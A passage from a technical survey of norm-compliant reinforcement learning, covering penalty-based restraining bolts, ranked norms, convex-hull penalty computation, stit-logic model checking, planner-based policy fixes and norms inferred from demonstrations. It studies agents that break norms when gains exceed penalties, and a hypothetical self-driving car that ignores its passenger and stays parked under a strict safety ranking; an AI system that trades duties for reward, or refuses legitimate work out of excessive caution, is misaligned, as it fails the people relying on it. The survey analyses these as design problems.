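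The researchers chose the penalties for all three merchants by trial and error. The experiments show that suitable penalties exist for these norms on one small map, but not how hard it would be to find them elsewhere.

### Obligation or price?

A normative restraining bolt adds penalties to an agent's ordinary reward, so the agent will break a norm whenever it gains more than the penalty by doing so. Suppose the pacifist merchant is carrying three items, each worth 100 points at the market, as on the miniature map, when bandits attack. If the market is ten steps away, the goods are now worth 300γ¹⁰, or about 105 points, which is less than the penalty of 120, so the merchant unloads. If the market is eight steps away, the goods are worth about 129 points, so the merchant fights, even though its duty is the same.

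Discounting also weakens the penalties for some violations. A merchant receives the penalty for missing a deadline only when the deadline arrives. If the deadline is sundown and sundown is 20 steps away, a penalty of 50 points counts for only about 6 now, while the merchant earns points immediately for stopping to gather wood.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot also violates norms, but only to avoid a more serious violation, as when it accepts a penalty of 2.97 for leaving a puddle on the floor. Their algorithm minimises violation penalties first and pursues ordinary goals second, so the robot would not leave a floor dirty merely to save time. The normative restraining bolt lets an agent weigh norms against each other, as people do in a dilemma, but it also lets the agent weigh a norm against ordinary goals, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of a duty.

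A designer can prevent the second kind of trade by making the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues trained vegan Pac-Man agents with a wide range of penalties for eating ghosts. As the penalty rose, violations and scores both fell until they levelled off. Beyond that point the agent behaved much as if the norm were a strict prohibition. The penalty at which this happens depends on the game and its rewards, so a designer can't determine the right penalty from the norm alone.

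*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a Lagrangian method to LTL safety rules. Such methods adjust the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance. They raise the weight on a constraint while the agent violates it more than the set limit allows, and lower it when violations fall below that limit. The designer therefore chooses how much violation to tolerate instead of how large the penalty should be.

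Even a large penalty captures only part of what a norm does. Suppose one merchant fells a tree with permission, so its penalty and refund cancel out. Another fells a tree without permission, but the wood brings it an extra 100 points, which exactly offset the penalty. Both get the same return, so the learning algorithm has no basis for treating them differently. The automata do distinguish them, because only the first merchant triggers the exception. A designer who wants to know whether an agent acted lawfully should therefore record the automata's states, because the total reward does not reveal whether it did.

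Institutions often need this kind of record. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that punishes different kinds of disobedience but otherwise responds to them differently. It logs some violations as a sign that the norm may need reform, and it excludes trolls from the reform process. If a norm only attached a penalty to an action, there would be no reason to distinguish between agents that had incurred that penalty.

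Philosophers have raised a related doubt about Anderson's definition. If "liable to sanction" means that others are permitted to punish the offender, the definition of duty already relies on permission. If s just means that someone has violated a norm, the definition is circular. The restraining bolt avoids this circularity because its designer starts with a norm and works out separately what would violate it. The penalty therefore enforces the norm but does not explain why anyone ought to follow it.

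*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) introduces a version of the restraining bolt that treats norms as arising from human values and allows an agent to break a norm when the values behind it justify doing so. The agent may still trade one consideration against another, but profit alone is not supposed to be a sufficient reason for a violation.

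## Ranking conflicting norms and finding the right penalties

Neufeld and colleagues chose the merchant's penalties by trial and error. A designer usually has a clearer idea of how the norms rank than of how large each penalty should be. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues therefore introduced the ordered normative restraining bolt. The designer writes a violation specification for each norm and ranks the norms, and an algorithm finds the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking.

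### A separate objective for each norm

Norm-guided reinforcement learning used one normative reward for all the norms together. The ordered bolt gives each norm its own reward of −1 per violation and its own set of Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

Q(task) + r₁ · Q(norm 1) + r₂ · Q(norm 2) + …

The weights r₁, r₂ and so on are the penalties. For given penalties, the best policy is the same as with a single combined reward, but the designer can now see how well a policy does on each norm.

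Suppose a merchant must reach the market before sundown and must stay out of danger. It has three policies, with these invented results:

| Policy | Deadlines missed | Dangerous cells entered | Return from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the poor road | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Take the rich road | 0 | 2 | 100 |

A policy is maximally compliant if, from every state, it does as well on each norm as any policy could do on that norm alone. The merchant has no such policy, because only staying at home is best for the ban on danger and only taking one of the two roads is best for the deadline. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a maximally compliant policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for every norm.

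A maximally compliant policy can still violate a norm. The pacifist merchant that has to cross one dangerous area violates the ban on danger whatever it does. Its policy is maximally compliant if it unloads its goods there and avoids the other area, because it then does as well as possible on both of its norms.

When norms conflict, the designer can ask for a prioritised compliance policy instead. The designer finds one by keeping only the policies that do best on the highest-ranked norm from every state, then narrowing these to the ones that do best on the next norm, and so on down the ranking. If the deadline ranks first, the first step keeps policies that take either road, and the second step selects the poor road. The merchant stays at home if the ban on danger ranks first.

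Such a policy always exists. At least one policy is best for the highest-ranked norm, whatever the starting state. Removing every action that is not optimal for that norm leaves a smaller decision problem, which has a best policy for the next norm, and so on down the ranking.

### What the guarantee covers

These policies minimise the expected discounted count of violations, in which a violation t steps away counts as γᵗ. A maximally compliant policy minimises this count for every norm, and a prioritised policy minimises it norm by norm in order of rank.

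As in norm-guided learning, a policy with the lowest discounted count may therefore commit more violations in total than another policy. Postponing an unavoidable violation also lowers the count. If the definition is taken literally, the merchant does better by waiting near home and entering the dangerous cell at the last moment that still gets it to the market before sundown.

Neufeld and colleagues also prove that every policy optimal under the computed penalties is a prioritised compliance policy. This guarantee again applies only if the agent has learned an optimal policy.

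### Convex hull value iteration

To compute the penalties, the algorithm has to compare the desired policy with the alternatives. Even a small environment has too many policies to list, but the algorithm can ignore most of them because no choice of penalties would make them optimal.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, illustrate this with a guinea pig that can run to one of four stashes of food:

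| Stash | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose each animal assigns weights to hay and carrot that add up to 1. An animal whose weight for hay is above 0.6 should go to stash 1, and one whose weight for carrot is above 0.6 should go to stash 2. All the others should go to stash 3. No animal should go to stash 4, although stash 4 has more hay than stash 3 and more carrot than stash 1. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term "convex hull" for the policies that are optimal under some set of weights, which here are the runs to the first three stashes.

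Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm, convex hull value iteration, finds these policies without listing all the others. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates one number for each action in each state, the estimated return. Their algorithm instead updates a set of vectors, each of which contains a return for every objective. An update has three steps:

1. For each state that the action might lead to, pool the vectors of all the actions available there and discard any that are not best under some weights.
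2. Average the vectors across the possible next states according to their probabilities, trying every combination, and discard again.
3. Multiply what remains by the discount factor and add the rewards for the present step.

When the sets stop changing, they contain the best achievable returns for every choice of weights. Barrett and Narayanan tried the algorithm on a resource-gathering game that later inspired the Travelling Merchant. In the game, an agent fetches two resources and may meet enemies on the way. Only six policies were optimal for at least one sensible choice of weights.

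Neufeld and colleagues need only part of the hull, because they fix the weight of the task at 1 and require every penalty to be positive. But the update averages over possible next states, so it requires their probabilities. The agent can still learn without a model of its environment, but computing its penalties requires one. This weakens the paper's criticism that rival methods work only with a model.

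### From a ranking to penalties

Once the algorithm has the hull, it picks out the prioritised compliance policy and solves a linear program, which is a problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. In the example, let r₁ be the penalty for missing the deadline and r₂ the penalty for entering a dangerous cell. The total returns are −r₁ for staying at home, 40 − r₂ for the poor road and 100 − 2r₂ for the rich road. If the deadline ranks first, the poor road has to win by some small margin, say 1 point. The program is then to minimise r₁ + r₂ subject to:

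- 40 − r₂ ≥ −r₁ + 1
- 40 − r₂ ≥ 100 − 2r₂ + 1

The second constraint requires r₂ to be at least 61, and the first then requires r₁ to be at least 22. With these penalties, taking the poor road returns −21 and the other two policies return −22. The constraints need a margin because penalties of 20 and 60 would make all three policies equally good.

The deadline ranks first here but has the smaller penalty, because the merchant's earnings at the market already give the merchant a reason to arrive. If the ban on danger ranked first, the penalty for danger would fall to about 50.5, and the penalty for missing the deadline could be close to zero. A reader therefore can't infer the ranking from the size of the penalties.

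### Three cases with the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues computed penalties for three norm bases and trained a merchant on each.

| Norms | Computed penalties | What the merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sundown; below that, stay out of danger | 15.5 for missing the deadline, 57.5 for danger | Crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second |
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, unload | 2.9 for danger, 67.7 for not unloading | Unloaded in the first area and avoided the second |
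| Do not extract wood; from step 15, a merchant without wood may extract some | 88.1 for extracting wood, refunded when the permission applies | Passed the first tree, extracted wood from the second, then stopped |

In the first case the merchant violated the ban on danger once, because it could not reach the market otherwise. It obeyed the ban after that, although the road through the second area had more resources. As in the invented example, the higher norm has the smaller penalty, probably for the same reason.

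The order of the two norms in the second case makes no difference, because they don't conflict.

The third case depends on keeping the Q-values separate. The designer suspends a norm or a permission by setting its weight to zero, and restores it by putting the weight back. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but doesn't have to recompute the hull or retrain the agent. This works only for norms included in training. The stored Q-values also predict outcomes under the agent's old policy, which may no longer be the best one after the change. None of the paper's theorems covers the agent's behaviour after such a switch.

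The computation for the first case took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and used up to 256 GB of memory. The other two ran on a machine with 16 GB. In the worst case, every policy belongs to the hull, and the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With five actions and 20 states, that is about 95 trillion policies. Each automaton also multiplies the number of states. The designer needs to compute the hull only once for a given environment and set of norms, but even two norms on a small map took a lot of computation.

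### Ranking values instead of norms

The Vienna group adapted this way of computing penalties from work on moral values. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) start from a value system, a set of values in order of preference. Each value has its own reward signal, positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The agent's own goal also counts as a value, called achievement, and at least one moral value must rank above it. A policy is ethical if it is best according to this order.

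They prove that suitable weights exist for any order of values in any finite environment. With one moral value and one goal, a rival policy may gain some reward by giving up some compliance. The weight on the moral value must exceed the largest ratio of reward gained to compliance lost, which exists because there are finitely many policies to compare. For more values, the proof combines the lower-ranked ones into a single objective and repeats the argument.

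In the example, a car should avoid pedestrians, avoid bumpy ground and reach its destination, in that order of priority. The hull contains 14 policies. A car that pursues only its destination scores 10 on achievement, but −20 and −7.5 on the two moral values. The ethical policy scores 6 on achievement and loses nothing on the moral values. The algorithm returned weights of 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and an ordinary Q-learning agent then learned the ethical policy.

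Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' linear program minimises the weighted return of the ethical policy. In the car example, the policy scores zero on both moral values, so this return is 6 whatever the weights are, and minimising it does not favour small weights. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the sum of the penalties instead.

To measure the cost, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used an artificial grid with one dimension for each value. With seven cells along each dimension, computing the hull took:

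| Values | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each added value multiplies the number of states by seven and the time by about 8, then 14, then 25. Choosing the ethical policy and solving the linear program took milliseconds. Reordering the values therefore takes little computing time, because the hull stays the same.

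Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) present the method in a journal article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. They use the same three values for the car and show that its ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values.

The two groups differ mainly in where the reward signals come from. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues let the designer decide which actions deserve praise or blame, whereas the Vienna group derives its signals from violation specifications, which also cover deadlines and exceptions. But a value system can rank the agent's goal above a minor value such as comfort, while the Vienna group always ranks the task below every norm, even a trivial one.

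Both groups have looked for ways to avoid computing the hull. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, extend the approach to several agents. They first train a reference policy with a deep-learning algorithm that ranks objectives, then search for a weight that leads ordinary agents to an equivalent policy. The search took about 86% of the computation because it trains agents repeatedly.

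*Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) proposes skipping this step. The ranking algorithm already adjusts internal weights during training, raising the weight on an objective when performance on it drops. The paper takes their final values as the answer. This needs only one training run, but the paper does not prove that an agent trained with those weights will learn the same policy.

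### The car that never leaves the garage

Under a strict ranking, no gain on a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues argued that this is a poor standard when chance is involved. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every drive carries some risk of a collision, while a parked car may carry none, so the prioritised compliance policy is to ignore the passenger's commands and stay in the garage.

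Computing the penalty would not solve this problem, because the algorithm would find one large enough to keep the car parked. If a trip earns 100 points and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision, any penalty above 100 million points is enough.

*Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) already raised this objection, noting that a strict order can be too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk in return for a large saving. The 2025 experiments could not reveal the problem because nothing in the merchant's world happens by chance. Ranking norms about conduct, such as keeping a safe distance, above norms about outcomes would not avoid it. Other drivers can make the car violate conduct norms too, so staying in the garage would again be the safest choice.

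Allowing a tolerance at each level can loosen the ranking. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a policy as acceptable on the first objective if it comes within a set distance of the best possible result. From these policies, the method selects those that come close enough to the best on the second objective, and so on. With a tolerance of one collision in 100,000 trips, the car could leave the garage. However, differences within the tolerance don't count, so the car could accept nine times the necessary risk to arrive a minute earlier, as long as it stayed within the limit.

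### A score that allows trade-offs

Neufeld and colleagues instead give each policy a score:

score = average return ÷ best possible return + Σ b^w(i) · (1 − average violations of norm i ÷ most violations possible)

The level of norm i is a whole number w(i), which is higher for more important norms. Two norms may share a level. The number b, which is at least 1, determines how strict the ranking is. If b is large enough, the policy with the highest score is the one that a strict ranking would choose. If b is 1, the norms and the task all count equally.

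Suppose one norm is at level 2 and another at level 1, and two policies earn the same return from the task. The percentages below are the values of the bracketed term for each norm.

| Policy | Higher norm | Lower norm | Norm score, b = 10 | Norm score, b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 101 | 9,560 |
| B | 96% | 40% | 100 | 9,640 |

Policy B does slightly better on the higher norm and much worse on the lower one. A strict ranking would choose B, and so does the score with b = 100. With b = 10, the score chooses A, because one percentage point on the higher norm is worth ten on the lower one, where A is twenty points ahead. The car also leaves the garage if the norm against collisions has a weight of 10 and a completed trip adds 1 to the score, because driving then scores almost 11 and staying parked scores 10.

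The designer uses an optimisation program to find penalties by trial and error. The program proposes a set of penalties, an agent trains with them, and the score of the resulting policy guides the next proposal. This doesn't require the convex hull, so it also works for the neural-network agents that the paper is mainly about. Neufeld and colleagues also tested the method on the merchant. Because the search doesn't look for the smallest penalties, it found different ones from the 2025 algorithm, but the merchant learned the same policy.

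In exchange, the designer loses the guarantee. The search tries only a sample of penalties, so it may miss a better policy, and each trial requires training. The score also permits trade-offs that a strict ranking would prevent. A large enough improvement on a minor norm or in the task return can outweigh additional violations of a major norm. With b = 10 and a norm at level 1, raising the return from zero to its maximum increases the score as much as ten percentage points of compliance with that norm.

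The exchange rate also depends on how many violations are possible. If an agent can break one norm four times in a game and another only once, a single violation of the first carries a quarter of the penalty at the same level. A designer who considers the two violations equally serious would have to correct for this.

The score is itself a weighted sum of the return and the violations. If the agent learned perfectly and the future were not discounted, the designer could calculate a suitable penalty for each norm without any search:

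penalty = best possible return × b^w(i) ÷ most violations possible

For example, with a best return of 1,000 points, b = 10 and a level-1 norm that the agent can break four times, the penalty would be 2,500 points. Real agents discount the future and learn imperfectly, so a different penalty may produce a better policy in practice, and a search can find it. The method also allows the designer to choose a score that is not a weighted sum, in which case a search is necessary.

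## Checking and repairing a policy that has already been trained

The methods so far use a set of norms to filter an agent's actions or shape its rewards. A designer may instead have a trained agent and want to know which obligations its behaviour meets. She can then change the policy where it fails instead of training a new one. Houssam Abbas and his co-authors at Oregon State University do this with a logic of agency and a model checker. Sebastian Adam and Thomas Eiter of TU Wien use a planner that overrides some of the trained agent's decisions.

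### Seeing to it that

Stit ("seeing to it that") logic describes what agents bring about by their choices. It represents time as a tree of moments that branches towards the future, and a history is one complete path through the tree. Each action open to an agent at a moment corresponds to the set of histories that remain possible if the agent takes it. The agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history that its chosen action leaves possible.

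Suppose a merchant stands at a fork where both roads lead to the market, and bandits may be waiting on the forest road. If the merchant takes the forest road, it sees to it that it walks through the forest. It does not see to it that bandits attack, because they stay away on some of the histories still possible after the choice. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) also defines a stricter version of "sees to it that p", which also requires p to be false on some history that was possible before the choice. In this stricter sense, the merchant does not see to it that it reaches the market, because it would have arrived by either road.

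To add obligations, the paper gives each history a number for how good it is. Roughly, one action dominates another if it turns out better whatever happens by chance and whatever other agents do. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p.

This definition yields few duties when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the quiet road is always worth 60 points, while the forest road is worth 100 without bandits and 0 with them. Neither road dominates the other, so the merchant has no duty to choose either, even if bandits appear on only one trip in a million.

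*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) therefore introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism, which compares actions by their expected value. If the chance of bandits is 30%, the forest road is worth 70 points on average and the merchant ought to take it. For a learning agent, the values are its rewards, and despite the theory's name they need not measure anybody's welfare. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) proposes a related logic in which the probabilities represent the agent's beliefs.

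Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn a Markov decision process into a stit model. The initial state becomes the root of a tree and each possible next state becomes a new moment, so a state the agent visits three times appears as three moments. The translation keeps the probabilities and rewards, and an action is optimal in the tree exactly when it is optimal in the original process. A learning agent therefore ought to bring about whatever its optimal policy would bring about.

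### Checking an obligation

An obligation can require that a statement about probabilities be true, such as that the agent has at least a 50% chance of reaching its goal while avoiding a pit. The researchers write these statements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Unlike an LTL formula, which is true or false of a single run, a PCTL formula is true or false of a state and depends on all the runs that might follow from it. For example, P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal) is true of a state if an agent starting there has at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard.

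A model checker is a program that works out whether a model satisfies a formula. For a formula of this kind it proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the agent's policy, so that only chance determines what happens next.
2. Give a probability of 1 to every state from which success is certain and 0 to every state from which it is impossible.
3. Set the probability for each remaining state to the average over the states that may follow it, and solve the resulting equations.
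4. Compare the probability at the initial state with the threshold.

In one of Makarova and Abbas's test environments, a robot moves among six squares, one of which is a hazard. Under the best policy, the robot goes south from the start. It has a one-in-ten chance of slipping into the hazard and is certain to succeed from anywhere else it might land. Its probability of success is therefore 0.9, which meets a threshold of 0.85 but not 0.95.

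A designer can run this check on the best policy to find out what the agent ought to do, and on the agent's actual policy to find out whether the agent does it. In 2024 the two researchers who introduced the logic added an algorithm for checking obligations and another for modifying a policy that fails to meet them.

They handle a contrary-to-duty obligation by checking the states that follow a violation, where a single LTL formula gives no guidance. For the pacifist merchant, the check would start in a dangerous cell with an attack under way and determine whether the best policy from there is to unload. The result doesn't depend on how the merchant got there or whether its best policy would ever have led there.

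The approach needs a state in which the violation has happened but the fallback obligation can still be met. It therefore suits cases involving apologies or surrendered goods better than Forrester's gentle murder, where the killing is itself the violation. After the murder, Smith can no longer choose to kill gently. A designer would have to add an artificial state in which Smith is committed to killing Jones but has not yet decided how.

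### Obligations drawn from a reward

The merchant example also exposes a problem with the definition of obligation, which is that obligations derived from an agent's own reward seem to reproduce every fault in that reward. If the merchant is rewarded only for trade, its best policy under attack is to fight, so model checking would show no obligation to unload. Likewise, a Pac-Man agent whose obligations come from the game's score ought to hunt ghosts.

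Shea-Blymyer and Abbas hold that choosing a utility function already embeds ethical and social values, and that designers need to make these values explicit. On this view, the Pac-Man result is useful because a designer who sees that her agent "ought" to eat ghosts knows that she has rewarded the wrong thing. This is a reasonable defence of the logic as a diagnostic tool, but the designer must already have another standard for judging the obligation wrong.

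Makarova and Abbas instead separate the agent's mission from its norms. Their example is a home care robot whose explicit reward is for finishing three tasks quickly: reminding someone to take her medication, helping her shower and making breakfast. The norms include the order of the tasks and letting her linger over her coffee. They suggest that satisfying the norms amounts to maximising a second, implicit reward. The robot should then consider only the policies that maximise the implicit reward and choose one with the highest explicit reward.

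The obligations then no longer come from the mission reward, but it is doubtful whether the implicit reward exists. Makarova and Abbas point out that some LTL requirements cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state, and they suspect the same is true of PCTL.

A small example supports their suspicion. Suppose a robot has three actions, which reach a goal with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 90% and otherwise end in a pit, and the norm requires a probability of at least 50%. The norm allows the second and third actions, so the implicit reward would have to make them equally good. With rewards attached to states, as in their paper, that is possible only if the goal and the pit are worth the same, and then the first action is equally good too. Any reward that favours the goal would permit only the third action.

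The alternative is to assign values to whole histories, but someone must then specify which histories are best, most naturally with a logical formula. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this is circular and seems to make the implicit utility unnecessary, contrary to the basic idea in stit logic that obligations derive from utilities. In practice, their method takes the norm from a formula the designer writes. This answers the objection about faulty rewards, but the utilitarian account of obligation then plays little part in the method, and their main proof does not use it.

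### Improving a policy under a constraint

Given such a formula, Makarova and Abbas look for the most rewarding policy that satisfies it. They adapt policy improvement, a standard method that changes a policy one state at a time. The algorithm begins with any policy that satisfies the constraint, and then does the following in each state:

1. For every available action, calculate the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action now and follows its present policy afterwards.
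2. Discard the actions whose probability is below the threshold, unless success is already impossible from that state.
3. Switch to the remaining action with the highest Q-value if this improves on the present one.

The repair procedure stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing. The paper proves that the final policy satisfies the constraint and that no single permitted change would improve it. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it could require changing several actions at once.

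The part of the proof about satisfying the constraint has a gap, because the algorithm applies the threshold to each state separately. Suppose a robot must reach a charging station with a probability of at least 50%. Its only action at the start is equally likely to drop it into a pit or take it to a corridor, from which its current policy is certain to reach the station, so its overall chance is exactly 50%. A higher-reward action in the corridor leads to the station only 60% of the time. The algorithm permits the switch because 60% is above the threshold, but the robot's chance from the start falls to 30%. Checking the whole policy from the initial state after each change would prevent this.

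Testing each state separately can also be too strict. In one experiment, the six-square robot had to reach a certain square with a probability of at least 30%. The best policy reaches it half the time and, when the robot misses, sends it to a square with a much larger reward instead. That policy is worth 78.71, but the algorithm stopped at one worth 26.03. The algorithm ruled out abandoning the target after a miss because the probability of reaching it from there would be zero, even though the constraint applied only to the starting state.

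Makarova and Abbas reduce the risk of getting stuck by occasionally choosing a permitted action at random. In a second test, the robot had to have at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without entering the hazard. At the best setting, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. This is a weak result, because the constraint excludes only policies that earn less anyway, so ordinary policy improvement would have found the same policy without it. The excluded policies that begin by going east are worth at most 78.71, compared with 168.42 for the best policy. The other excluded policies sometimes leave the robot circling without ever reaching a goal.

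The algorithm did find the best policy for both constraints in an even smaller environment with four states. Each test took less than 0.2 seconds, but the environments were so small that the researchers could find the best policy by listing every policy. The constraints also only required the agent to reach or avoid certain states, and Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work.

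### Policy fixes

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that is already in use when somebody adds a norm. Their example is a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining takes time, and they want the car to keep operating until a new policy is ready.

The researchers call their remedy a policy fix. Each violation carries a penalty, and the fix is the policy with the smallest total penalty under the worst behaviour of the environment. If several policies tie, the fix is the one that stays closest to the agent's own ranking of actions by Q-value. The "smallest change" therefore means choosing the actions that the agent rates as highly as possible, which may not mean changing the fewest decisions. A second version, which the researchers used in their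 experiments, maximises the expected reward minus the worst-case penalty. This prevents the agent from getting stuck when no fully compliant plan exists.

The planner is a program in answer set programming, which the Vienna group has also used as a deontic engine. One part of the program generates a sequence of actions, and another checks whether the environment could cause that sequence to violate a norm. In Adam and Eiter's game Gardener, an agent has to reach a target cell without stepping on plants or on frogs, which hop about unpredictably. A plan is safe only if the agent would avoid stepping on a frog however the frogs hop. If there is no safe plan, the program searches for one with as few violations as possible.

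Planning of this kind takes a huge amount of computation over long periods. The researchers therefore plan only k steps ahead, carry out the first step or two and plan again. They also ignore everything beyond a certain distance from the agent. With k = 1, the method is essentially the normative supervisor.

### Results with longer plans

In Gardener, the agent killed fewer plants when it planned further ahead. On grids of 100 by 100 cells with 1,000 plants and no frogs, the trained agent killed 11.2 plants a game on average. Planning one step ahead reduced this to 6.0, and planning six steps ahead reduced it to 2.7. Frogs made the computation much slower. On grids with 250 plants and 250 frogs, planning six steps ahead within a radius of five cells took 6.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.4 seconds for planning one step ahead. Reducing the radius to three cells cut the six-step time to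 1.4 seconds, with about the same number of deaths.

Adam and Eiter also tested the vegan norm in Pac-Man, including a maze of 28 by 27 cells with four ghosts. These are the results over 1,000 games for the agent that had learned to hunt, with planning limited to a radius of five cells:

| Steps planned ahead | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy fix | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
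| 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 83% | 2,126 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 85% | 2,156 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

Checking a single move, as the supervisor does, accounts for most of the improvement in compliance. Longer plans remove about two-thirds of the remaining violations, and the agent wins more games than it did without the norm. In the two-ghost maze that Neufeld and colleagues used, the agent ate about 0.02 ghosts a game when planning six steps ahead and 0.05 when planning one step ahead, compared with 0.043 under the supervisor. The average time to compute a fix was at most 54 milliseconds in every Pac-Man test, which is fast enough for the game.

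A third experiment used a network router that decides which data to keep in a small store. One norm forbade it to keep news for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade it to discard government content less than 20 steps old. Across five simulated scenarios, planning three steps ahead cut violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370 and violations of the government content norm from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in a scenario with so many requests for government content that the store filled up and the router had to discard some of it. The router followed a standard rule of discarding whatever it had used least recently, rather than a learned policy, so the experiment shows that the planner can correct other kinds of decision-maker but adds little evidence about learning agents.

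### What the planner needs

The planner needs an abstract model of the environment, which somebody has to write as a logic program. The model must describe what each action does and what else might happen, such as where a frog can hop. Unlike the model checker, the planner doesn't need probabilities, but without them it is cautious, because it treats an unlikely violation as seriously as a likely one.

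Adam and Eiter also treat every norm as a maintenance obligation, which the agent must satisfy at every step. This covers bans on eating ghosts or killing plants, but not a duty to reach the market once before sundown. They argue that answer set programming can handle contrary-to-duty obligations because it can attach different penalties to different violations, but their experiments include no such obligations. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning*, addresses contrary-to-duty obligations with a similar combination of Q-learning and planning. He tests it on an extended version of FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake.

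The original policy fixes use a table of Q-values to rank the agent's actions, which limits them to fairly small environments. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) extend the method to agents that use neural networks. They apply fixes as the agent acts and also build them into the network through further training. Lopez-Miguel describes this as reinforcement learning from demonstrations, in which an agent learns partly from examples of good decisions.

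Replacing the table with a network lets the agent handle more states, but the network still depends on the planner for its corrections. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the deep-learning version, like the tabular one, needs an abstract model and handles only maintenance obligations. Somebody therefore still has to describe the environment to the planner, and the method still cannot handle duties with deadlines.

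## Norms from several sources: observed behaviour and supervisors that weigh arguments

Every design so far starts from a single written, undisputed norm base. But many real norms are unwritten, such as the manners people expect in a lift, or come from several sources that may conflict, such as a device's maker, its owner and the law. Some researchers therefore infer norms from what people do. Others keep the norms explicit but let several parties contribute them, and resolve conflicts by weighing arguments.

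### Inferring a ban from recorded games

Originally, the agent had to work out the ban on eating ghosts for itself. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Ritesh Noothigattu and his co-authors gave the agent 100 recorded games in which the player left the ghosts alone. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, and assumed that this reward was a weighted sum of pellets eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing. The method gave eating a ghost a negative weight about four times as large as the weight for losing the game.

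The player in these games was another program. The researchers had trained it with an explicit penalty of 1,000 points per ghost and made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. The player's reward made eating a ghost at most twice as bad as losing, so the method recovered the ban but not its relative importance. It also helped that one of the four features was the number of ghosts eaten, because the method can't detect a ban on something that no feature records.

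An agent trained on the inferred reward ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games and averaged 1,269 points, compared with 1,676 for an agent trained on the game score. An orchestrator chooses which of the two policies to follow at each step. It is trained on a reward that weights the inferred reward by λ and the game score by 1 − λ. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator followed the score policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, then followed the inferred-reward policy while the ghosts could be eaten. An observer can see which policy is in control, but not why that policy prefers one move to another.

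### Several demonstrators

In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) infer a separate reward from each demonstrator and then learn how to weight these rewards. During training, an expert sees two runs at a time and picks the better one. The program updates its estimate of the weights after each answer and selects pairs of runs whose comparison should be especially informative.

In one test, six people are lost in a burning building, and the agent earns its ordinary reward by standing at a fire extinguisher. After 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40 for fighting the fire. A method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone saved about as many people but scored only 12 for fighting the fire, even after 1,000 comparisons. That method could not make good use of the ordinary reward.

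In a second test, an agent delivers packages on a grid that also contains people who need help, dirty tiles and fragile vases. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, but both avoided the vases. The researchers then trained an agent on the two inferred rewards and, in every comparison, preferred the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. The weights on the rewards can't be negative, so no mixture of two rewards that discourage breaking vases can encourage it. This protection weakens when another reward ignores vases, and agents that gave more weight to deliveries broke more of them.

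Programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers in these tests. When a tenth of the answers were random, the agents matched the requested priorities much less closely. Someone must also still settle disagreements between the combined demonstrators, and in MORAL a single expert does this by answering the comparisons.

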